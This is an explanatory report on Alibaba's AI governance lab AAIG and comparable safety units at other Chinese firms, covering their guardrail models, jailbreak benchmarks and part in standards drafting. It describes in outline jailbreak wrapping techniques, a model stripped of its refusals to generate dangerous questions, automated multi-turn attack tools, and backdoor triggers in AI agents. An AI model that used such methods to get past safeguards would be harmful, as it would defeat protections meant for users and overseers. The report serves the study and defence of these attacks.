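# Alibaba's AI governance lab (AAIG) and its influence on AI governance in China

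## What is AAIG, and what does it do inside Alibaba?

Alibaba's AI Governance and Sustainability Lab (AAIG) is a research and engineering unit of Alibaba Group, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud-computing company. Some English sources translate its name as the AI Governance and Sustainable Development Laboratory. Its staff build software that detects harmful content and abuse, and they study ways to make AI systems safer, fairer and harder to attack. The lab's governance work is mostly engineering, and its known releases are content filters, test sets and AI models. Other units produce Alibaba's policy papers, ethics reviews and main AI models. Outside sources often credit all of this work to "Alibaba" alone, so assessing AAIG's influence on AI governance in China first requires working out which unit did what.

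### Origins on a marketplace

Alibaba announced the lab on 13 July 2021. According to uSMART's *阿裏(09988.HK)成立人工智能治理與可持續發展實驗室*, a Hong Kong broker's notice of the announcement, the lab would develop sustainable, reliable, trustworthy and usable AI. It would also build trust mechanisms for the digital economy, punish conduct that harms merchants and users, and protect innovation. Its research list had a similar practical bent:

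- multimodal analysis, which combines text, images and other kinds of data
- adversarial learning, which prepares models for inputs that someone has designed to fool them
- causal networks
- multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment
- the fairness and explainability of algorithms

The notice puts the staff at more than 100 algorithm engineers. Synced's *Alibaba Announces the Establishment of Artificial Intelligence Governance Laboratory*, a technology news item, gives 120 researchers. The lab already had an AI service called Green Net, which identifies risky content. Alibaba claimed that it had more than 200 uses inside and outside the group and a cumulative total of over 10,000 business customers. uSMART does not explain what counts as a use or how many of the customers were still active.

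A lab with this origin would naturally start with fraud, counterfeits and prohibited content. Outside merchants write most of the listings on Taobao and Tmall, Alibaba's main Chinese shopping sites, so swindlers and sellers of fake or banned goods reach buyers through Alibaba's own pages. There are too many listings for people to review, so software has to check them first. When a filter blocks a listing, the seller can alter the picture or reword the text and try again, which gives Alibaba a good commercial reason to study adversarial learning and to analyse pictures and text together. The announcement, made 16 months before the release of ChatGPT, did not mention chatbots.

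### The neighbouring units

AliResearch is the unit most easily confused with AAIG, because this policy research institute has its own AI Governance Center. Fu Hongyu directs the center, according to a University of Hong Kong biography, and writes reports and articles on AI governance and data policy. He is also head researcher of Alibaba's technology ethics committee. He therefore links AliResearch to the committee, but the biography does not mention AAIG.

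Alibaba formed its technology ethics committee in 2022 to set rules for its own AI research. Alizila, the company's news site, reported at the time that seven independent experts in technology, law and philosophy would sit on it with Alibaba's lawyers, compliance staff and members of DAMO Academy, the group's research division. Cheng Li, then chief technology officer, headed the committee and called it "a gatekeeper for tech innovation". The committee adopted six principles, including privacy protection, safety and accountability. The chief technology officer still chaired it in 2025, and also ran a working group that reports to the Sustainability Steering Committee, a body of senior managers. Individual businesses, including Taobao and Tmall Group and the cloud division, carry out ethics reviews under the technology ethics committee's guidance. AAIG has no stated place in this structure.

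Alibaba Cloud, which sells computing power and hosted AI services, does safety engineering for its customers. *Core Technical Interpretation and Best Practices of Responsible AI*, a 2024 talk by Lin and Zhang at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, presented Alibaba Cloud's protections for preparing data and for training, fine-tuning and running models. The Qwen team builds Qwen, Alibaba's family of large AI models, many of which anyone can download. Alibaba's web page *Model Governance* forbids Qwen users to engage in fraud, the exploitation of minors and unauthorised surveillance, among other things. Alibaba says it enforces these rules with automated checks, human review and user reports, but does not name the unit responsible.

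AAIG's current head, size and reporting line do not appear to be public, and the 2021 headcount may be long out of date. Yicai Global's *Alibaba CEO Eddie Wu to Head Firm’s New AI Steering Committee* described a 2026 overhaul of the structure above the lab, intended to manage AI more centrally at group level. It is unclear how this affects AAIG.

### The regulators and standards bodies

Chinese AI companies work under several state and semi-official bodies with overlapping roles. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of online content and generative AI. The national committee TC260 writes the country's cybersecurity standards, including those for generative AI. The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), a standards body under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, has published a joint report with Alibaba on large-model governance, according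 to Longport's *Alibaba has proposed a governance path for AI*. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the same ministry, tests models and works on standards. The AI Industry Alliance of China (AIIA), an industry body close to CAICT, issued the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments*. Signatories, including Alibaba, promise, among other things, to run regular penetration tests and disclose their safety measures.

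A large part of the Chinese rules concerns content security, which means keeping illegal, politically prohibited or harmful material out of a system's output. Frontier risk is a separate concern about severe harm from the most capable models, through help with weapons or cyberattacks or through loss of human control. AAIG's background in screening listings prepared it mainly for content security, and most of its research on language models has remained in that area.

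### From image attacks to chatbots

AAIG's first known research release was the Adversarial Benchmark, published with Tsinghua University in June 2021, a month before the lab's public launch. Synced describes it as the first platform for comparing attacks on AI systems with defences against them. After ChatGPT's release, Alibaba researchers took the same approach to language models, studying both attacks and defences. AAIG's share of that work varies from paper to paper.

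*Oyster-I* (2025), signed "Alibaba AAIG", starts from the premise that many risky questions come from people in distress or under a false belief, and that a flat refusal may push them to rephrase the question or try a less careful service. AAIG treats the conversation as a leader-follower game, in which the model chooses its reply by anticipating the user's likely next move. It trains the model towards the "pearl point", its term for the reply that helps most while staying within safety limits. On AAIG's own benchmark of such cases, the model scored 0.5627, below GPT-5's 0.6075 but above every other open model in the comparison. On the highest-risk questions, AAIG reports that 93.94% of the model's replies were safe, against 79% for GPT-5.

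*Strata-Sword* (Zhao, Duan and colleagues, 2025) sorts jailbreaks, prompts that try to get a model to break its safety rules, by how much reasoning they require. Its author list does not show which unit was responsible, but *Oyster-I* refers to "our built Strata-Sword jailbreak benchmark", which confirms that AAIG was involved.

The evidence linking S-Eval to AAIG is nearly as strong. *S-Eval* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists only Zhejiang University and Alibaba Group as affiliations, but five of the researchers later co-authored an AAIG paper. The team fine-tuned a Qwen model to remove its refusals, so that it would write dangerous questions on demand, and trained a second model to judge the answers. The 220,000 test cases consist of 20,000 basic questions, half in Chinese and half in English, and 200,000 versions that wrap those questions in one of ten jailbreak techniques. They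 cover 102 kinds of risk, and the researchers ran them on 21 language models.

AAIG's part in *CValues* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is unconfirmed. *CValues* tested Chinese-language models on safety and on "responsibility", meaning positive guidance and care for the person asking. Crowdworkers attacked a chatbot, and experts in fields such as law and psychology were asked for 100 trick questions each. Most models did well on safety but had more trouble with responsibility. The paper lists Alibaba Group and Beijing Jiaotong University as affiliations, and the data was released under DAMO Academy's name. Two of the paper's authors, Fei Huang and Jingren Zhou, are also credited on the Qwen3 technical report, which suggests that *CValues* came from Qwen's side of the company.

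### YuFeng-XGuard

The fullest view of the lab's current work comes from its guardrail model, which checks the requests sent to another model and that model's answers for prohibited or harmful content. Lin, Liu and colleagues released it in January 2026 under the signature "Alibaba-AAIG" (*YuFeng-XGuard*, 2026). It does for chatbots roughly what Green Net did for business customers' content, but the operator has much more freedom to change the rules.

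XGuard accepts a user's request, a model's answer, or the two together. With the text comes an instruction that lists 28 risk categories and one for safe content, each under a short code. The categories come from S-Eval and fall into nine groups:

- crimes and illegal activities
- hate speech
- physical and mental health
- ethics and morality
- data privacy
- cybersecurity
- extremism
- unqualified financial, medical or legal advice
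- risks to minors

Some entries reflect Chinese content rules as well as general safety. "Social disruption" covers incitement to illegal assemblies, and another category covers ideologies that advocate the overthrow of established systems. The list barely covers frontier risks. It has entries for hacking and for weapons "such as firearms and explosives", but no separate category for biological or chemical weapons or for loss of control over an AI system.

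The model's first output is a single code for the category that fits best. The probability behind that code serves as the confidence score. An operator sets a threshold for each category, and the system treats the text as unsafe when

*s*<sub>c</sub> ≥ *τ*<sub>c</sub>,

where *s*<sub>c</sub> is the score for the risk category *c* and *τ*<sub>c</sub> is its threshold. A bank might set a low threshold for financial advice and a high one for rude language. Because the decision needs only one output step, it is fast enough for live traffic. If a reviewer wants more, XGuard goes on to generate a written explanation.

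Those explanations deserve some caution. In *YuFeng-XGuard* AAIG presents them as exposing the model's internal reasoning, yet the code comes first, so the explanation cannot have contributed to it. The training objective has the same order. It maximises

log *P*(code | input) + log *P*(explanation | code, input),

which rewards the model for justifying a verdict that it has already given. AAIG also tried the reverse order on a version trained with two million examples. When that version explained first and classified second, its score on multilingual requests fell from 76.25 to 74.19. The researchers concluded that the generated reasoning did not consistently support accurate judgements. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct labels, raised the explain-first score to 79.34, but it did little for the fast mode and AAIG left it out of the final model. An auditor who reads an XGuard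 explanation is reading a justification after the fact.

An operator can change the rules without retraining XGuard by writing them into the instruction in ordinary language. The operator can add a category under a new one-letter code, or widen or narrow an existing one. In AAIG's example, an online shop adds a category for prohibited and restricted merchandise, including hunting tools. A user then asks for three selling points for a mousetrap that also catches weasels, and XGuard assigns the request to the new category with a confidence of 0.67. The shop would block the request at a threshold of 0.5 but allow it at 0.8.

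To teach XGuard this flexibility, AAIG had a larger Qwen model write new rules for existing examples. Some rules kept the original verdict and others reversed it, so XGuard had to apply the rule it was given instead of its built-in standard of harm. AAIG also trained XGuard on 2.8 million general examples, which larger models had labelled and a stronger model had checked.

XGuard comes in two sizes, both built on the Qwen3 architecture. The full model has 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. The small model has 0.6 billion and was trained to imitate the full model's outputs, a process known as distillation. It was not trained on changeable rules, a feature AAIG offers only in the full model.

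AAIG tested both against open guardrail models from Meta, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and others, and against Qwen3Guard, a competing model that Alibaba's own Qwen team had released a few months earlier. It compared the models by F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that really are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful texts that the model flags). A perfect score is 100.

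| Average F1 score | XGuard 8B | XGuard 0.6B | Qwen3Guard 8B, better mode | Best model from outside Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests, general | 82.8 | 82.5 | 78.1 | 79.4 (PolyGuard 7B) |
| Answers, general | 85.7 | 84.8 | 83.6 | 81.8 (GPT-OSS-SafeGuard 20B) |
| Requests, multilingual | 83.9 | 80.8 | 85.7 | 82.7 (PolyGuard 7B) |
| Answers, multilingual | 83.8 | 80.7 | 82.6 | 79.8 (GPT-OSS-SafeGuard 20B) |
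| Requests, jailbreaks | 97.6 | 97.2 | 93.7 | 94.2 (PolyGuard 7B) |
| Answers, jailbreaks | 82.3 | 79.6 | 72.3 | 81.5 (GPT-OSS-SafeGuard 20B) |
| Requests, passing safe content | 93.7 | 90.9 | 79.9 | 83.6 (GPT-OSS-SafeGuard 20B) |
| Answers, passing safe content | 80.8 | 78.1 | 66.3 | 75.5 (GPT-OSS-SafeGuard 20B) |

XGuard leads in every row but one, and the small model's results are striking for its size. The results are harder to interpret because XGuard's categories and a key part of its training data came from S-Eval, which also supplies tests in six of the eight rows. Both rows on passing safe content and the row on answers to jailbreaks use only S-Eval tests. XGuard 8B loses its lead on general answers when S-Eval is excluded, averaging 84.9 on the other six tests to Qwen3Guard 8B's 85.9. On general requests it stays ahead without S-Eval, by 81.7 to 78.7, but most of that margin comes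 from one test of harmless requests that sound dangerous, where XGuard scores 41.9 and Qwen3Guard 21.5. Although 41.9 is still a poor score, the advantage matters because guardrails that block innocent questions annoy users.

The changeable rules worked better in e-commerce, Alibaba's own field, than outside it. In a simulated e-commerce test with new categories, *YuFeng-XGuard* reports an F1 score of 0.91, where 1 is perfect, against 0.77 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-SafeGuard. When the rules widened or narrowed existing categories, the score fell to 0.75, with a precision of 0.65, so about one flag in three was wrong. A general Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters did slightly better on both tests when it reasoned at length first, but it used much more computing power.

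### Has AAIG worked on Qwen itself?

AAIG's role in safety training inside a model, as distinct from building a filter around it, is hard to establish. *YuFeng-XGuard* has 15 contributors, and its bibliography lists none of them as an author of the 2025 Qwen3 technical report. This suggests that the teams are separate, but it doesn't rule out help that earns no authorship, such as test data or advice.

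Most of the visible links between AAIG and Qwen involve AAIG using Qwen models. They provided the base for XGuard and for S-Eval's question writer, and AAIG used them to label training data. There is also one sign that AAIG's work is used on Qwen models. Yuan and colleagues report that an unnamed "industrial partner" uses S-Eval to test several language models that serve millions of people. Alibaba is the only company among their affiliations, so it is very probably the partner, and Qwen models are the obvious candidates for the testing.

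Alibaba's web page *Business integrity* states that Qwen models were among the first to earn enhanced-level certification under China's national standard for generative AI safety. The page credits the company as a whole and does not mention AAIG, so it also leaves the lab's role in Qwen's safety unclear.

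## How does AAIG compare with similar units at other Chinese companies?

In formal structure, the closest match to AAIG is a department at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which has a name, a leader and a safety mandate. But ByteDance created it only in October 2026, more than five years after AAIG, and assigned it the frontier risks that AAIG has mostly not worked on. Tencent, Baidu, SenseTime and Ant Group also do safety work, although the known examples come from a mix of security teams, research groups and committees. Alibaba also divides its safety work among at least five units, so the closest equivalents to some of these companies' projects are in Alibaba units other than AAIG.

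Outsiders know little about how any of these companies organise their AI governance work. The main source on several of them is Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise that studies AI safety in China. Its 2024 review, *The State of AI Safety in China*, describes corporate ethics and governance practices as "largely a black box". Its 2025 review, *AI Safety in China*, concentrates on public commitments and executives' statements because companies disclosed so little about their internal practice.

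### Tencent, Baidu and SenseTime

Tencent, which runs the messaging app WeChat, published a report in January 2024 with a full chapter on value alignment, the effort to make a model's behaviour fit human values. Alibaba had published a report on robustness, human values and watermarking a month earlier. Concordia AI knew of no earlier major report from a Chinese lab on frontier safety. Tencent's chapter discussed the resources OpenAI was putting into "superalignment", its programme for controlling systems more capable than people. It also covered scalable oversight, or supervising a model on tasks that people cannot easily check. Someone at Tencent was evidently following the frontier debate closely, but a survey of OpenAI's research is weak evidence of how Tencent trains or tests its own models.

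That report is policy writing, which AliResearch mainly handles at Alibaba, rather than AAIG. For example, AliResearch's Fu Hongyu wrote the report *AI Security as A Global Public Good*, according to the University of Hong Kong (2025). Concordia AI credits the two companies' reports to "Tencent" and "Alibaba" without naming a unit.

WeChat AI, a Tencent research group, does work closer to AAIG's. It worked with Peking University to study backdoor attacks on AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with a model so that a hidden trigger later makes it misbehave. The researchers had substantial success against agents that shop online and agents that use other software tools. AAIG's jailbreak tests also study attacks, but ones made through the prompts that users type. A filter such as XGuard might miss a backdoor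 trigger in a prompt, because the trigger can be an innocent-looking phrase.

Baidu runs China's best-known search engine and the chatbot ERNIE Bot. In April 2024, its security team published an article on red-teaming, in which testers simulate attacks on a system to find its weaknesses. The article treated red-teaming mainly as a content security task and cited China's rules and standards for generative AI. It also covered jailbreaks and described how OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for alignment problems, disinformation and help with biological weapons. The Baidu team's priorities look much like AAIG's, with an emphasis on prohibited content and on users who try to get around the controls. The passage on GPT-4 shows that the team is aware of frontier risk, but not that Baidu has run similar biological tests on ERNIE.

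SenseTime became known for computer vision, software that recognises faces, objects and scenes. Its best-known governance body is an ethics committee that reviews its products. Alibaba's technology ethics committee is a better comparison than AAIG, whose engineers build and test software. A committee can ask who will use a face-recognition system and for what purpose, which a content filter cannot determine. The committee's influence depends on whether it sees a product early enough to change it and whether sales managers can overrule it.

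### Ant Group

Ant Group, the Alibaba affiliate that runs the payment app Alipay, has its own safety teams outside AAIG. In December 2023 Ni Xingjun, a senior vice-president who chairs Ant's Technology Strategy Committee, claimed that nearly 20% of the technical staff working on large models were engaged in "ethics construction". He also said Ant had put people and computing power into assessing the models' risks and defending against them.

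Concordia AI could not verify the staffing figure, which came without the size of the team or a definition of ethics work. A fifth could be ten people on a team of 50 or 200 on a team of 1,000. If Ant counts the staff who label prohibited content, the figure partly measures compliance work that every Chinese chatbot developer has to do. Ni also had a reason to choose a flattering definition. Kai-Fu Lee, the investor who founded the AI company 01.AI, and other prominent people were calling for companies to devote a minimum share of staff or funding to AI safety, with proposals ranging from 10% to 20%. Concordia AI did find partial support for Ant's claims, because Ant staff played a leading role in writing an international standard on language-model security.

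Ant's later technical work is easier to check. CAICT and Ant jointly tested DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They found sensitive categories of content in 6% of the reasoning processes and labelled this a "new type of content security risk", according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. A filter that checks only final answers would miss such material. Agents that can spend money are also an obvious worry for a payments company like Ant. It worked with Tsinghua University on a five-layer security framework covering the life cycle of the AI agent OpenClaw, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

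### ByteDance

ByteDance set up two units with similar names within three months. The first, reported in August 2026, is a top-level department for AI data and safety. It grew out of a global data team formed in 2023, and its leader, Wang Yinglei, used to oversee platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok. Despite its name, the department works largely on data. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) describes its work as finding, generating and cleaning training data, setting standards and checking quality.

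The second unit, Seed Model-Alignment & Preparedness, is the one that resembles AAIG. It belongs to Seed, the team that builds ByteDance's AI models. Yan Lin leads the unit and reports to Wu Yonghui, the head of Seed, according to *字节跳动Seed单独设立大模型安全与对齐部门* (吕, 2026), a short item in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The department takes in ByteDance's Responsible AI team and some of the staff who worked on chat models.

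By May 2024, the Responsible AI team had already published papers on watermarking and on unlearning, which removes particular knowledge or behaviour from a trained model. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, listed one of the unlearning papers among the best machine-learning safety papers of 2023. Concordia AI left the team off a chart of Chinese research locations because the researchers who did the work were in the United States.

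The new department's remit extends well beyond content security to the safety of AI agents and the risk that a model could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026), which draws on an internal email, adds that the staff will write specifications for model behaviour, train models to follow them and monitor risks. Seed also advertised for ten researchers in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California, and promised them computing capacity comparable to that of the teams building its most advanced models, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026). If ByteDance keeps that promise, the computing capacity will matter more than the headcount, because safety researchers need a lot of it to train and test large models. So far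 the evidence for the department consists of an email and a recruitment post, with no results yet.

The state-backed newspaper The Paper called Seed the first frontier AI lab in China to set up a standalone department for safety and alignment. AAIG is much older, but it appears to be separate from the Qwen team, so its existence does not contradict the claim.

### Who can stop a product?

Alibaba lets some specialists block a product, but AAIG is not known to be among them. According to Alibaba's sustainability report for the year to March 2025, security experts at Alibaba Cloud join a project from the start and can veto a product's design. New apps and features for mainland China also have to pass a privacy review before launch. Both checks are binding, but they deal with ordinary security and personal data.

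Ethics review is less clear-cut. Alibaba uses a checklist that covers compliance, informed consent, transparency and fairness, and it matches the procedure to the level of risk. According to Alibaba's *2026 阿里巴巴環境、社會和治理報告* (2026), the review also covers model weights, datasets and code that the company plans to release openly, because open projects spread widely and are hard to trace. This is sensible for the developer of Qwen, since nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. But the report's account of ethics review mentions no veto for the reviewers like the one the cloud security experts have. It also presents XGuard and S-Eval as Alibaba's work and does not mention AAIG.

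ByteDance has not announced a veto for its new department either. Yan Lin reports to the executive in charge of building the models, which should give the safety staff early access to them, but the same executive has to weigh a safety warning against a launch date. AAIG seems to have more distance from Alibaba's model builders, which may make it easier to criticise Qwen but harder to change it.

The state makes the final decision on whether a public chatbot can launch. The developer must submit a safety assessment that tests the model against a bank of risky questions, and regulators try the model themselves before launch. Provincial and national cyberspace authorities must both approve it. Concordia AI counted 302 registered systems by the end of 2024 and compared the process to licensing. The tests concentrate on prohibited content, discrimination and other domestic concerns, so a company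 cannot rely on them to catch a model that is good at designing weapons. An internal veto would therefore matter most for frontier risk, but none of these companies is known to have given its safety researchers one.

### The units side by side

The table compares the units or bodies whose work is best known. "Undisclosed" means the company does not appear to have made the information public. A dash means Concordia AI and the news reports above do not cover the point, though the company may have published it itself.

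| Unit or body | Founded | Reports to | Power to stop a product | Publications and tools | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba: AAIG | July 2021 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Research papers, test sets, XGuard | Content security |
| Tencent: WeChat AI, and the unnamed writers of the 2024 report | — | — | — | Research on agent backdoors, report on value alignment | Attacks on agents, some frontier risk |
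| Baidu: security team | — | — | — | Article on red-teaming | Content security |
| SenseTime: ethics committee | — | — | Reviews products; power to block them — | — | Ethics of products |
| Ant Group: unnamed large-model teams | — | — | — | Test of DeepSeek R1, agent security framework | Content and agent security |
| ByteDance: Seed Model-Alignment & Preparedness | October 2026 | Wu Yonghui, head of Seed | Undisclosed | Earlier Responsible AI papers; no tools announced | Frontier risk and agents |

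### Why the same rules produce different structures

Chinese regulation gives all these companies a reason to employ content security staff but leaves them considerable freedom over where in the company to put those staff. Registration involves testing the product, regardless of how the company is organized. The AIIA commitments of December 2024 include a promise to build safety teams, which a company could fulfil with a laboratory, a department or a few people in its security office. Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and a ByteDance subsidiary signed the commitments, according to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025).

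The companies' original businesses explain some of the differences. Alibaba needed filters for several shopping sites and for outside customers, and a central engineering lab could serve them all. SenseTime sells vision systems, whose dangers depend heavily on who buys them and for what purpose, so a committee that reviews products makes sense. Outside pressure may also have mattered, since the US government restricted exports to SenseTime in 2019 over the surveillance of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Ant's interest in agents fits its business, where one mistaken action can empty an account. Ant also depends on the goodwill of regulators, who halted its stock-market listing in 2020, so it has another reason to advertise its spending on ethics.

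Baidu fits this pattern less well. As a search company, it has long experience of keeping prohibited material out of its results, and a chatbot raises the same problem in the answers it writes. This would explain why Baidu's red-teaming article focuses on content security, but not why the article came from a security team, since Baidu could equally have given the job to its search or model staff.

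This explanation fits social media companies least well. Tencent and ByteDance both run huge platforms for users' posts, but ByteDance has put a frontier safety department inside its model lab, Seed, and Tencent is not known to have done the same. ByteDance's ambitions for its models seem to explain the difference better than its social media business does. Seed aims to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work, and it recruits in the United States, where more researchers specialise in frontier safety. Timing also matters, because ByteDance acted in late 2026, when agents with internet access were drawing scrutiny in both China and the United States, whereas Alibaba founded AAIG before chatbots had become a regulatory problem.

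Ambition alone cannot explain the pattern either, because Alibaba also builds frontier models. It has published OpenSandbox, software that confines AI agents to a restricted environment, but has not announced a department like ByteDance's within the Qwen team. This is possibly because Alibaba already had AAIG and its ethics committee when frontier risk became a concern, and could add tasks to existing units. But ByteDance also had an existing team and chose to reorganise it. With so few companies and so much undisclosed, the most that can be said is that the original business shaped the older content security teams, while decisions about frontier risk depend more on each company's plans for its models.

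### What is distinctive about AAIG

AAIG stands out most for its marketplace origins, which still shape its work on language models. The clearest result is that XGuard can apply a shop's own rules, which goes beyond the legal minimum and is useful to businesses with very different products. AAIG also puts its name on its papers and models, so outsiders can examine some of its work in detail. They have less evidence for assessing Ant's staffing claim or ByteDance's plans.

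AAIG's release of a guardrail model is less unusual, since the Qwen team has released one too. Working with universities is also common. AAIG and Ant have both worked with Tsinghua, and WeChat AI has worked with Peking University. Much like Baidu's security team, AAIG concentrates on prohibited content and jailbreaks, a focus that follows from what regulators test.

AAIG also does not seem to be Alibaba's usual representative in policy discussions. The World Internet Conference, a Chinese-led international body, lists staff of Alibaba Cloud, Ant, Baidu and Tencent as contributors to its report *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), but the list does not mention AAIG. Someone from the lab could still have contributed, since companies do not always list staff by their exact unit.

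## Has AAIG influenced Chinese standards and regulation?

No known document credits AAIG with a part in any Chinese AI standard or regulation. Alibaba as a company, however, helped draft the national standard for generative AI services and wrote a safety report with CESI. Its cloud division also led an international standard, though not one about safety. No Chinese rule is known to have come from an Alibaba proposal. It is easier to show that Chinese rules influence AAIG, because they create demand for the kind of screening software it builds.

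### How China writes an AI rule

CAC and other Chinese ministries issue binding measures on AI, which set out companies' duties in fairly general terms. TC260 then writes standards that an inspector can check companies against, along with practice guides on narrower questions.

The rules on labelling AI-generated content followed this route. CAC and three other agencies published the measures in March 2025, according to Loeb & Loeb's *China’s AI-Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025). The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), which issues national standards, covers the methods for visible and hidden labels in a mandatory standard, *网络安全技术 人工智能生成合成内容标识方法* (2025). TC260 then added six practice guides, according to the World Internet Conference's report on AI standards, *全球人工智能标准发展报告* (2025).

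The national standard for generative AI services, SAMR's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025), is formally a recommendation, but according to its introduction it supports the registration and testing of services that can sway public opinion. A company that needs approval for a chatbot therefore has a strong reason to follow it.

Companies can take part in writing standards and regulations by joining a drafting group, commenting on a public draft or describing their technical practice to the drafters. Their effect is often hard to see from outside. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, compares the draft and final versions of a CAC rule on AI companions. The final version covers only services that offer continuous emotional interaction. It also replaces a requirement that a person take over the conversation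 in a crisis, such as a suicide threat, with one for "necessary intervention measures". Both changes make compliance easier, so companies probably wanted them, but the final text does not show who asked for them.

### What counts as influence

The weakest evidence of a company's influence is its name on a list of contributors, since that could mean a year of drafting or one email of comments. Evidence that the company's staff led the drafting is stronger, because the leaders usually write the first text and have a large say in which comments to accept. The strongest evidence shows that a particular provision came from the company's proposal, for example through a published comment or a drafter's account.

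Alibaba formed a technology ethics committee in 2022, and in April 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other institutions required companies to set up AI ethics committees. This similarity is not enough to show that Alibaba influenced the rule. The Chinese government also issued an opinion on strengthening technology ethics in 2022, and Alibaba may have been following it.

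### Alibaba on the drafting lists

The most important drafting list is in the national standard for generative AI services, in force since 1 November 2025. SAMR names 41 drafting organisations, including Alibaba Cloud but not AAIG. CESI is listed first and Alibaba Cloud eighth, just after Baidu. Ant Group has its own entry, as do Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and many universities.

The standard also names 84 individual drafters, without their employers. One is Peng Juntao, very probably the Alibaba contributor of that name to the World Internet Conference's standards report. TC260's *网络安全标准实践指南* (2026), a draft guide to the secure use of AI, lists the same name, along with Zhang Rong, whose name matches an Alibaba Cloud contributor to another World Internet Conference report. Alibaba Cloud is one of the guide's drafting organisations. A few standards specialists seem to represent Alibaba in these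 groups, although their unit within the company is not public.

AAIG's absence from the lists proves little, because they name registered companies and Alibaba has several. Alibaba Cloud Computing helped draft the national standard, and Alibaba (China) appears in the World Internet Conference report. 中国电子商会's *《生成式人工智能知识产权指南》团体标准（征求意见稿）编制说明* (2025) lists a third company, Alibaba (Beijing) Software Service, among the 39 drafters of a guide to generative AI and intellectual property. The video company Kuaishou led the drafting.

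AAIG's ideas could also have reached the national standard through academics. Zhejiang University, Alibaba's partner on the S-Eval test set, is third on the standard's list of drafters. But there is no evidence that S-Eval shaped the standard, which has its own list of 31 risks, much shorter than S-Eval's. AAIG has no known role in the labelling standard either.

### The safety report with CESI

CESI is also Alibaba's partner on a seven-part report about large language models. The chapter on safety and governance, published on 17 April 2025, describes Alibaba's controls from training to use. Concordia AI summarised it in issue 20 of its newsletter, AI Safety in China.

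Alibaba trains the model on examples of good answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers, using data tailored to Chinese regulations and culture. Data labelers follow detailed rulebooks, and the system logs their actions so that others can trace mistakes.

Alibaba's testers attack the model before release. They use Moyu, a platform that simulates real deployments, and RedChain, a program that generates attacks automatically. RedChain can combine text with other media, switch languages and spread an attack over several turns of a conversation.

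Once the model is in use, the system first looks for a suitable reply to each question in a library of pre-approved answers. If it finds none, it screens both the user's question and the model's reply for prohibited content. Alibaba says it improved on Prompt Guard, Meta's filter for malicious inputs, by reducing false alarms. It also uses Constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges answers against written principles, in this case safety, appropriateness, positivity and relevance.

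Alibaba grades each application by its industry, ethical sensitivity, technical features and audience, and gives riskier ones more oversight. A system counts as high-risk if it could seriously affect public safety, privacy, social order or economic stability. The chapter also argues that licences for open AI models may need tighter limits on use than ordinary open-source licences have.

Concordia AI's summary attributes all this to Alibaba without naming a unit. AAIG is a plausible source for some of the tools because of its experience with jailbreaks and filters, but Alibaba Cloud and the Qwen team are also plausible sources.

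The report is good evidence that Alibaba has access to the institute listed first on TC260's drafting list, but much weaker evidence that Alibaba shaped the national standard. SAMR issued the standard only eight days after the chapter appeared, and a draft had been public since May 2024. Alibaba may have described the same practices to CESI earlier, during drafting, but it may equally have built its controls to satisfy the draft.

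### Policy papers and conference reports

Alibaba's policy work appears to come from outside AAIG. *全球人工智能治理与中国方案*, a draft paper on global AI governance from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, has two authors from Alibaba Group, Gu Dengchen and Liu Ming, and two from Tsinghua. It seems to date from mid-2024. Its bibliography includes an article that Gu published through AliResearch, so Alibaba's contribution probably came from policy researchers there.

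The paper argues that governments should regulate AI in a way that helps it develop. It warns that rules introduced too early could discourage the industry, and it calls a lack of development the greatest risk. Its proposals include a United Nations scientific body on AI modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

The United Nations later created a scientific panel on AI, and in February 2026 it appointed Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud, as one of the 40 members. This is weak evidence of AAIG's influence. Many people had proposed an AI panel like the UN's climate panel, and Wang serves in a personal capacity and has run a government-founded laboratory since 2023.

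Alibaba's part in the World Internet Conference's work looks modest. Peng Juntao and Lei Yongqiang of Alibaba (China) contributed to the standards report, and Wang Xingguang and Zhang Rong of Alibaba Cloud contributed to the safety report. The safety report's list of contributors includes people who only sent comments, so being listed doesn't show a large role. The standards report ends with case studies from companies such as SenseTime, JD and 360, but none from Alibaba.

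### Where companies led the drafting

Alibaba Cloud led work on one recent international standard, but it has little to do with AI governance. Alibaba Cloud (2026) announced in January that the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications technology, had approved the standard as F.748.72. It describes systems that combine data from cameras, laser scanners, radar and maps into a single view of a road or port, and use generative AI to fill in what the sensors cannot detect.

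Ant Group has led work on a subject much closer to AAIG's own. *Large Language Model Security Testing Method* (Wang and Peng, 2024) sets out a procedure for testing how well language models withstand deliberate attacks. The World Digital Technology Academy, an organisation set up in Geneva under a UN framework, published it as a standard in April 2024. Weiqiang Wang of Ant is listed first among the lead authors, and according to Concordia AI, Ant employees wrote most of the text.

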